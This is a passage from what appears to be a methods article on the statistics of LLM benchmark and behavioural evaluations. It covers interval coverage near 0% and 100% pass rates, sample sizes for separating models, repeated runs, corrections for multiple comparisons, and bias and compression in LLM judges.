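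They call the result "fairly catastrophic". The shortfall at 100 questions is only 2.5 points, but that is an average that includes many pass rates in the middle of the scale, where the simple formula does well. Behavioural evaluations of safety-trained models often have pass rates near 0% or 100%. At a true pass rate of 99%, a binomial calculation shows that the simple interval from 100 scenarios contains that rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of samples have no failures.

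*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a larger set of simulations that puts more weight on extreme pass rates. The simulations used twelve pass rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination. The table gives the results for 95% intervals.

| Interval | Coverage with 15 scenarios | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
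|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| With t multiplier | 72.2% | 83.7% | 16.6% | 0.21 |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.21 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.23 |
| Beta | 96.7% | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.21 |

Wilson intervals are about as wide on average as intervals that use the t multiplier, but they contain the true rate far more often because they stay wide in the samples where the simple interval becomes far too narrow. The Beta interval does well on average but is less reliable at extreme rates. If the true failure rate is 2% and the test has only ten scenarios, a single failure puts the lower end of the interval above 2%.

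The simple formula did better on samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo treated the score on each full benchmark as the truth and drew small subsets from it. The formula's intervals contained the true score 84.9% of the time with 15 questions and 94.9% with 100. Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning, and presumably fewer of the scores were close to 0 or 1. A behavioural dimension near its ceiling is more like the extreme simulated cases.

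Graded scores are less of a problem if they are reasonably spread out. On a simulated scale of 1 to 5, ordinary t intervals had about 95% coverage even with 15 scores, and their coverage never fell below 92.7%. But the distribution closest to the ceiling gave a 5 only about half the time, so the simulations don't show what happens when nearly every score is a 5. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where Arawjo included some extremely skewed distributions, the t interval's coverage fell as low as 37.6%. An interval calculated on a logit scale, with Clopper-Pearson used when the scores did not vary, always had coverage of at least 90.4%.

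### The case for the simple formula

Miller, whose simple interval Anthropic recommends, does not appear to have replied to the criticism in print. One argument for his approach is that clustered standard errors easily extend it to related scenarios, such as several questions about one passage. Bowyer and colleagues simulated that case too, and the intervals from clustered standard errors also had too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had coverage close to 95% at every sample size.

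Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. They decline to name a sample size at which the formula becomes safe, because that depends on the data.

A more direct defence comes from *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for survey respondents. It uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a standardised mean can be from normal:

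$$\text{largest error in any probability} \le \frac{0.4748\,\rho}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It grows as scores become more skewed. With at least 100 responses and $\rho$ no higher than 2, the error is below 0.1, and the paper uses this bound to justify ordinary significance tests.

This is weak support for a 95% interval, since an error of up to 0.1 is twice the 5% error rate the interval is supposed to have. The guarantee also weakens as the pass rate approaches 100%. For pass/fail scores, $\rho$ is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.2 at 95% and 9.9 at 99%. At 99%, the theorem needs about 2,200 scenarios to guarantee an error below 0.1. The guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, so the actual error is often smaller, but the theorem can't justify using the simple formula on 100 scenarios that nearly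 all pass.

### Ten of the rarer outcome

For pass/fail scores, the number of scenarios matters less than the number of times the rarer outcome occurs. If failures are rare and a test should produce about $k$ of them, the earlier formula for the relative error of the standard deviation becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

With ten expected failures, the relative error of the estimated standard error is 16%, the same as for a standard deviation estimated from 20 normally distributed scores. The chance of seeing no failures is then less than one in 10,000. The table shows how the coverage of the simple interval improves as the expected count of the rarer outcome rises.

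| True failure rate | Scenarios | Expected failures | Chance of no failures | Coverage of simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 88% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | Below 0.01% | 93% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% | 93% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Below 0.01% | 96% |

A reasonable working rule is to trust the simple standard error only if the test is expected to produce at least ten of the rarer outcome, whether that is a pass or a fail. This takes 20 scenarios at a pass rate of 50%, 100 at 90%, 200 at 95% and 1,000 at 99%. The cutoff of ten is a judgement, not a sharp boundary. Arawjo uses the same kind of count when comparing several models, but switches to a safer correction when it falls below five.

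When planning a test, the tester has to guess the failure rate, perhaps from a pilot. Afterwards, the observed number of failures is a rough guide. If a simple interval runs past the end of the scale, there are far too few failures to trust the standard error. This happens with one to three failures in any test of 15 or more scenarios. Repeated failures on the same scenario count as one failure.

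For graded scores, a rough equivalent is to count the scores that differ from the most common one. That count is one in the earlier example of 99 scores of 0.9 and one of 0.4, and the standard deviation would be zero without the transcript that scored 0.4.

A test that falls short of ten can still be informative, but the tester should report the count and a Wilson interval instead of a standard error. For example, 2 failures in 100 scenarios give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 0.6% to 7%.

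### Dimensions with a handful of scenarios

A benchmark can have hundreds of scenarios and still have very few for each behaviour. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They argue that a tester should treat each sub-task separately and can't use the size of the whole benchmark to justify the simple formula. They are clearly right about claims on a single dimension. Small categories matter less for the overall mean if the mix of dimensions is fixed in advance, because the simple formula then tends to overstate the error slightly.

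A dimension with fewer than 20 pass/fail scenarios can't meet the rule of ten at any pass rate, because it can't produce both ten passes and ten failures. If a model passes all five scenarios in a dimension, the Wilson lower bound on its pass rate is 0.57, so it may still fail about four times in ten.

A graded scale helps only a little. Suppose five scenarios score 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 out of 5. The mean is 4.6 and the standard error is 0.24. With the t multiplier of 2.78, the 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 5.3, past the top of the scale. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

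Dimensions with few scenarios also create false contrasts within one model. If a test has 13 dimensions of 20 scenarios each, and a model has a 5% chance of failing any scenario, then on average between four and five dimensions will show a perfect score with a standard error of zero, and the rest will show at least one failure. A reader could conclude that the model is stronger on some dimensions than others, when its underlying failure rate is the same on all of them.

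Zeros beside every model are stronger evidence than a zero beside one, but how much stronger depends on whether the models fail on the same scenarios. Suppose ten models each have a true failure rate of 5% and are tested on the same 20 scenarios. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten pass every scenario is about 1 in 29,000. If they all fail on the same 5% of possible scenarios, the chance is 36%, and adding more models doesn't lower it, because the result depends only on whether the test includes any of those scenarios.

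Repeated runs don't help either, for the same reason. The tester has to add new scenarios, or merge related dimensions into a larger category and give up claims about each dimension. Petrova and Burden's safety category, for example, has 104 scenarios, which is enough for the simple formula if a model fails at least a tenth of them.

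## How many scenarios are needed to separate two models

A standard error can be accurate and still too large to separate two models. Before running a test, a tester can calculate how many scenarios they need to detect a given gap between the models' scores, or the smallest gap they can detect with a given number of scenarios.

### The sample-size formula

Model A's score minus model B's varies across scenarios, with standard deviation $\sigma_D$. With $n$ scenarios, the standard error of the mean difference is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. In the usual test, the models count as different when the mean difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

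A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors is not enough, because chance pushes the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. To pass the threshold in 80% of tests, which statisticians call a power of 80%, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The smallest gap that meets this requirement is the minimum detectable difference:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

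Solving for $n$ gives the sample-size formula:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

The variance of the differences depends on how closely the two models' scores move together:

$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the models' scores across scenarios. It is zero if each model gets its own set.

Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the tester wants to detect a gap of 0.05. If each model gets a separate set of scenarios, $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.32 and the tester needs about 1,000 scenarios per model. If both models face the same scenarios and their scores correlate at 0.5, $\sigma_D^2$ falls to 0.16, and about 500 shared scenarios are enough.

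A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for tests with right answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, so a tester should measure the correlation in a pilot. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that multiplies only one model's variance by $1-r$, even though the difference contains noise from both models. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

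The table shows the minimum detectable difference when the standard deviation is 0.4.

| Scenarios per model | Separate sets | Same scenarios, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of scenarios needed to separate them. With Bloom's 300 transcripts per model and behaviour, the smallest detectable difference between two elicitation rates near 0.5 is about 11 percentage points if the models' errors are independent.

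A gap can be statistically significant on a test that is too small to detect it reliably. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 commonsense questions, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a p-value of 0.049. If the true gap is that size, a repeat with the same number of new questions would reach significance only about half the time, and reaching 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

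Fewer scenarios are enough if the aim is only to predict the result of a full benchmark run. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results in random order to see how soon a partial run could show which of two agents scored higher. Huang allowed 5% errors in each direction and up to a quarter of comparisons left undecided. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks to meet these limits and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, while SWE-bench Lite did not meet them even at 95%. These figures ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so they don't show how many tasks are needed to support a claim about new ones.

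### Two answers near the ceiling

As pass rates approach 100%, a fixed gap in percentage points takes fewer scenarios to detect, but a fixed gap in logits takes more. Separating models that pass 97% and 99% of scenarios takes about 765 scenarios per model, compared with about 9,500 for models that pass 58% and 60%. If one model is instead always 0.5 logits ahead of the other, separating them takes about 250 scenarios when the weaker model passes 50%, and about 8,200 when it passes 99%.

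Both calculations are correct, but they hold different things fixed. For two similar pass rates near $p$ and separate sets of scenarios, a fixed gap of $\delta$ points requires

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

A fixed gap of $\Delta$ logits shrinks near the ceiling to about $\Delta\,p(1-p)$ points. Substituting this for $\delta$ moves $p(1-p)$ from the top of the fraction to the bottom:

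$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

The table uses the exact pass rates instead of these approximations.

| Weaker model's pass rate | Scenarios per model for a 2-point gap | Scenarios per model for a 0.5-logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 250 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 460 |
| 90% | 3,200 | 860 |
| 97% | 765 | 2,800 |
| 99% | Impossible | 8,200 |

The two-point gap at the top is easier to detect because it is a much larger difference in behaviour. Going from 97% to 99% removes two-thirds of the failures, a gap of 1.1 logits, while going from 58% to 60% is a gap of 0.08 logits.

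The right column depends on the purpose. A company that can tolerate a 1% failure rate but not 3% needs the difference in points, while a researcher ranking models by an underlying tendency needs the difference in logits. The researcher will usually do better with harder scenarios than with thousands of easy ones. The figure of 765 is approximate because the better model's expected number of failures is below ten.

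### Miller's split between scenarios and runs

So far each model has responded once to each scenario. Miller extends the split between scenario variance and run variance to repeated runs. If $x$ is a model's average score on a question over endless repeats, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of its answers to one question, then with $K$ runs of each of $n$ questions

$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2/K}{n}$$

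A model's average score varies because questions differ in difficulty and because the model's answers to the same question differ between runs. Adding questions reduces both sources of variance, while adding runs per question reduces only the second. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong, and the questions' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, running it six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

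Miller's sample-size formula applies this split to the difference between two models:

$$n = \frac{7.85\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' long-run averages. The whole bracket is $\sigma_D^2$ from the simpler formula.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions if there is no answer noise and $\omega^2$ is 1/9, and he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is an arithmetic error. He assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, which gives an $\omega^2$ of 1/12 and therefore 727 questions. The same error affects his second example, in which going from one run to ten on 198 questions lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

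The assumption of no answer noise matters far more. The table uses the corrected $\omega^2$ for a three-point gap, with an answer variance of 1/6 for each model.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 3,630 |
| 2 | 2,180 | 4,360 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 5,810 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,170 |
| Unlimited | 730 | Unlimited |

With one run per scenario, the test needs about five times as many scenarios as it would without answer noise. Repeating runs reduces the number of scenarios needed but raises the total number of runs. If new scenarios take no effort to create, running each one once is the most efficient design.

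Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise. In his example, making a model always give its more probable answer eliminates the variance between answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same trade-off on the coding benchmark CRUXEval, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but came mostly from the questions at 0.2 and mostly from the answers at 0.8.

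### What correlated runs are worth

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each. Dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ would treat the runs as 1,000 independent scores, but runs of the same scenario tend to agree. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios, which is also the correlation between two runs of one scenario. The number of independent scores that would give the same precision is

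$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{nK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the denominator is $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 122 independent scores. Running each scenario once would give 100, so ten times as many runs add only about 22. Even unlimited runs would bring the total only to $100/0.8 = 125$. The pooled calculation gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.9.

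In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools. With 100 scenarios and ten runs each, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to about 270 independent scores at the lowest correlation and 125 at the highest. Mustahsan and colleagues correctly advise spending a fixed budget on more tasks before more runs, but their paper contradicts this by giving a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs.

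Pooling repeated runs can make any difference look significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers a model that repeats its answers exactly. Rerunning it adds no information, but enough reruns can make the p-value computed from the pooled runs arbitrarily small. This error is most likely on small tests because testers repeat them most. In autumn 2025, for example, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran the 30-question mathematics test AIME25 ten times and the 12,000-question MMLU-Pro once.

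The problem also arises with repeated verdicts from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated how often judges accept wrong answers. On one benchmark, intervals that treated repeated ratings as independent were about twelve times narrower than those from a model that allowed for correlation. In all 42 settings tested, the narrow intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels.

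Clustered standard errors solve this by adding up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of scores and $c$ runs over the groups. If the scores in a group are all high or all low, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

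A group can be several related scenarios, such as Bloom's variants of one base scenario, or the repeated runs of a single scenario. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. To compare two models, the tester applies the formula to the difference between their scores on each scenario.

### Why studies disagree about repeated runs

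Wang recommends averaging over repeated runs because it can greatly increase statistical power. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (June 2026) advises running a short pilot and then using the rest of the budget for new problems. They disagree mainly because they measure different errors.

The June study measured the error in each model's score separately. It ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out.

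Wang measured the error of the difference between two models, in which most of the shared difficulty cancels but the randomness in the answers doesn't. Wang's published figures for SWE-bench Verified show both quantities, in percentage points:

| Quantity | Standard error with one run | What remains after unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Difference between two models | 1.9 | 0.22 |

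Averaging repeated runs can reduce the standard error of a single score by about 18%, and that of the difference between two scores by almost 90%. For models that pass about half the questions on HumanEval, Wang estimates that an unpaired test with one run needs a gap of about 12 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

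Repeated runs help more when the two models are alike. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from the answers. For different finished models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, it was typically less than half. On a behavioural test, models may react to different features of a scenario, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did with elaborate backstories. These differences don't cancel, so repeated runs would help less.

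Temperature also contributes to the disagreement. The June study used a temperature of 0.3, while Wang found that answer noise usually dominates between 0.7 and 1.

Cost matters too. The June study gives a formula for the most efficient number of runs per problem:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between scenarios}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new scenario}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

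Its own data imply that repetition is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. The same formula works for the difference between two models' scores if the variances are those of the difference and a run means one response from each model. If a new SWE-bench task costs as much as one run, Wang's figures put the best number of runs per task, $K^*$, at 0.7 for measuring a single score, which in practice means one run, and at about 9 for comparing two models.

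If new scenarios take almost no effort to produce, running each one once is best in both cases. This is often nearly true of behavioural evaluations, because tools such as Bloom generate scenarios automatically. However, checking the scenarios still takes work, and a tester who has to use a fixed benchmark can't add new ones.

The limited evidence from behavioural tests also favours variety over repetition. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) estimated that going from five repeats to ten would raise the reliability of tests of models' preferences from 0.35 to 0.38, while going from five measuring instruments to ten would raise it from 0.35 to 0.52.

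Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, question an assumption behind all of these calculations. If a model has a fixed chance $p$ of passing a scenario and its runs are independent, the number of passes in $K$ runs follows a binomial distribution with variance $Kp(1-p)$. Buran and Čadek found more variation than this on AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. They modelled it with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance of passing vary. In its usual form, the variance of the number of passes is

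$$Kp(1-p)\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

A smaller $\kappa$ means more extra variation. With $\kappa = 9$, ten runs have 1.9 times the binomial variance. Rankings hardly changed when Buran and Čadek allowed for the extra variation (the correlation with the original rankings was at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

The implication for repeated runs depends on the source of the extra variation. Buran and Čadek start from a Rasch model, in which a scenario is equally difficult for every agent. If one agent has a lasting problem with a particular scenario, its results will look too variable for the Rasch model. Miller's formulas already include this variation in the variance between scenarios, so they still apply.

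But if an agent's chance of passing shifts from one session to another, for example because a website is slow that day, runs from the same session are correlated. Dividing the run variance by $K$ then overstates how much repeated runs reduce the error, so the tester should spread the runs over several sessions. The June study found no differences between its five runs, but it had submitted them in a single batch, so it couldn't detect changes over time.

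A pilot with two or three runs per scenario gives a rough estimate of the two variances. In the June study, a pilot like this on half the problems estimated the ratio of run variance to problem variance with an error of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with a typical ratio of 0.34. That is accurate enough to choose between one run and ten per scenario, but not between three and four.

Averaging over enough runs or scenarios makes even a trivial gap statistically significant if it is consistent, so the tester needs to decide beforehand how large a gap matters. And as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, adding scenarios does not remove a judge's bias towards particular models.

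### Many models and many dimensions

The sample-size formula allows a 5% chance of a false positive in one comparison. Ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 585 comparisons across 13 dimensions. If all the models were equal, about 29 of these comparisons would come out as significant.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but comparisons that share a model are correlated.

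The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowered the rate in the simulation to 4%. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons $m$, the next with 5% divided by $m-1$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

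To plan for a Bonferroni correction, the tester replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with a larger multiplier. The table uses the earlier example of a 0.05 gap, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5.

| Comparisons | Multiplier | Shared scenarios needed per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 500 |
| 6 (four models, one dimension) | 2.64 | 780 |
| 45 (ten models, one dimension) | 3.26 | 1,080 |
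| 585 (ten models, 13 dimensions) | 3.93 | 1,460 |

The cost rises slowly, since 585 comparisons need only about three times as many scenarios per dimension as one.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under a second, equally defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a corrected threshold of 0.0033.

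Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance or, for pass/fail scores, a Friedman test. A significant result doesn't identify which models differ, so the tester still has to compare them in pairs and correct for multiple comparisons.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these tests, ranks nine models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and discusses only the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. It still corrects for all 36 pairs, and after the correction three of the adjacent pairs can no longer be told apart. A tester who names a single comparison before seeing any results needs no correction for it.

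For a first search through many dimensions, a tester may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences rather than the chance of reporting any false positives. It misses fewer real differences, but the tester should use new scenarios to confirm the differences it finds.

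## How the judge limits the spread of scores

More scenarios make a model's mean more precise, but they don't change how the judge scores. A judge may use only a narrow band of the scale, let one general impression decide the score on every dimension, or give good and bad responses the same score. Any of these can bring the models' means closer together than their behaviour warrants. A judge may also favour particular models, which moves their means apart for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being measured.

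### Compression

Score compression occurs when a judge uses only part of the scale, so different responses get similar scores. Detecting it requires another judge's scores for the same responses. Student essays provide some of the best data because people have already marked them.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. The gap between weak and strong essays was therefore 278 points smaller in the judges' scores than in the human ones.

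Part of that shrinkage comes from errors in the human marks. The fifth of essays with the lowest marks includes some decent ones that a marker treated harshly, and even a perfect judge would score those higher. Sunkavalli therefore treats the two figures as upper bounds. As a check, he took English essays that two trained people had each marked, sorted them by the first person's marks, and compared the judges with the second person, whose errors were independent of the sorting. All 11 judges in this check compressed the scores on two of the four essay sets, but they didn't on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth.

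*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured compression as a regression slope. Three language models and two versions of a classifier called Jev rated 258 essays by learners of English on six traits, each with five levels. A slope of 1 would mean that a judge's rating rises one level for each level the human rating rises. The judges' slopes, averaged over the six traits, ranged from 0.27 to 0.43.

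Errors in the human ratings flatten these slopes too. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared one human rater with the other, the slope was 0.50. That is a lenient benchmark, because they compared the judges with the average of both raters, which contains less error than a single rating. If two raters correlate at 0.5, a similar third rater would have a slope of about $2 \times 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$ against their average. So for the same difference in quality, the judges' ratings moved roughly two-fifths to two-thirds as far as a human's would.

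The judges also rarely used the top of the scale. Of the human ratings, 36.3% were at the two highest levels, while none of the five judges placed more than 4.2% there. For grammar, GPT-5.6 Luna put 192 of the 258 essays at the lowest level. The human raters had used that level once in 516 ratings, so the floor effect came from the judge rather than the essays.

A judge that compresses scores into a narrower range can leave models as easy to separate as before. If it shrank every difference between models and all its own noise by the same factor, reliability would stay the same. The standard errors would also shrink, so the test would look more precise even though it separated models no better.

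The main loss of information comes from rounding. Suppose a judge's unrounded score for a response of quality $q$ is $7 + 0.2(q - 5)$ on a scale of 1 to 10, and it reports the nearest whole number. Every response with a quality between 3 and 7 then gets a 7. If two models' responses stay within that range, with one model averaging 4 and the other 6, they will both average 7 with a standard error of zero, however many scenarios the tester adds. A little randomness in the judge's scores before rounding would help separate them, because the better model would get an 8 slightly more often.

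Changing the scale does not reliably fix a narrow spread of scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 numerical scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. The average on Arena-Hard was 97.4 when the judge used a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 88.3 on an unusual scale of 0.3 to 0.7. Scores depended more on the scale for tasks that called for qualitative judgement than for tasks with checkable answers. Larger and stronger judges generally distinguished good responses from bad ones better, and their scores depended less on the scale.

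*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found compressed scores on subjective rubrics. On an objective rubric for task quality, judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. Rubrics for sycophancy or warmth are presumably closer to the subjective kind.

Judges also differ in how harshly they score. The 12 judges on the ENEM essays differed by up to 219 points in their average score, although they all correlated about equally well with the human marks. A constant offset cancels when one judge scores every model and the scores stay clear of the ends of the scale, but not when a tester changes the judge between models. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points, so a model scored by the newer judge would look much worse than an identical one scored by the older judge.

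### Halo across dimensions

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a response influences the response's score on every dimension. A table with 13 columns of scores may then contain little more information than a single column would.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare models' Arena-Hard answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

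High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect on their own, since a good model may well be correct, complete and safe at once. But the criteria include both completeness and conciseness, so one would expect the scores to correlate less than they do.

The overall verdicts didn't follow closely from the criteria either. Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas that predict the verdict from the five criterion scores. The formulas left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Random noise also counts as unexplained, so these figures overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. Still, readers could not assume that the DeepSeek verdicts reflect the rubric's criteria.

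A halo effect shrinks real differences on one dimension and creates false ones on others. Suppose a judge scores 13 dimensions, and each score is weighted 80% on the response's average quality across all 13 and 20% on its quality on that dimension. Two models are identical except that one is three points worse on sycophancy, so their average quality differs by 3/13, or 0.23 points. The judge's scores then differ by $0.8 \times 0.23 + 0.2 \times 3 = 0.78$ points on sycophancy and by 0.18 points on each of the other 12 dimensions. With enough scenarios, all 13 gaps would be statistically significant.

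Petri is vulnerable to this problem because its judge scores each transcript on many dimensions at once. The general factor that Petrova and Burden found is harder to explain this way, because they tested each behaviour with separate scenarios.

Human raters show halo as well. Sunkavalli measured the correlation that remained between a rater's sub-scores after a statistical model had removed essay quality and the rater's harshness. He first compared judges on the Brazilian essays with people on the English ones, as he had planned in advance, and the judges seemed slightly worse. When he put both on the same essays and traits, the result reversed:

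| Essay set | Median judge | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first, and he regards the question as open. His more useful result for testers is that scoring each dimension in a separate call roughly halved the halo for six cheap judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. On Arena-Hard, separate scoring changed the raw scores a lot but left the ranking of models the same. Separate scoring may therefore matter more for profiling one model's strengths and weaknesses than for ranking models on any one dimension.

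### Repeatable scores from an undiscerning judge

A judge can give the same response the same score every time and still fail to tell good responses from bad ones.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, found that their judge's scores barely varied. They built three AI systems that design maths and science lessons, ran each with four Gemini models on ten learning objectives, and had the judge score the 120 lessons on a standard teaching rubric. Every lesson got the top mark of 3 on two of the four criteria, alignment with the objectives and active learning, so the standard deviation on those criteria was zero for all 12 combinations of system and model. Twenty practising teachers also reviewed lessons from the three systems, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the judge was "less discerning than the expert teachers".

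The evidence for that is mixed. The teachers' written comments clearly favoured one system, but their rubric scores agreed with one another no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.016). The best argument against the judge is that it gave every lesson full marks for active learning, the only criterion on which the teachers' average scores differed significantly between systems. But that difference was modest, so the lessons may have been nearly equal.

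To measure repeatability in Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had each judge score 50 transcripts five times, with a unique element in every prompt so that cached responses could not produce false agreement. The Claude judges, especially Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied a lot, particularly for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. They varied more when GPT-5 judged without extended reasoning, and more on transcripts with higher average scores.

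This doesn't show that the Claude judges were more accurate. To test accuracy, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The experiment also favoured these judges, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judging prompts using those models' mistakes and had picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores. Responses that deserve a 2, a 5 and a 9 are easier to rank than responses that all deserve an 8 or a 9.

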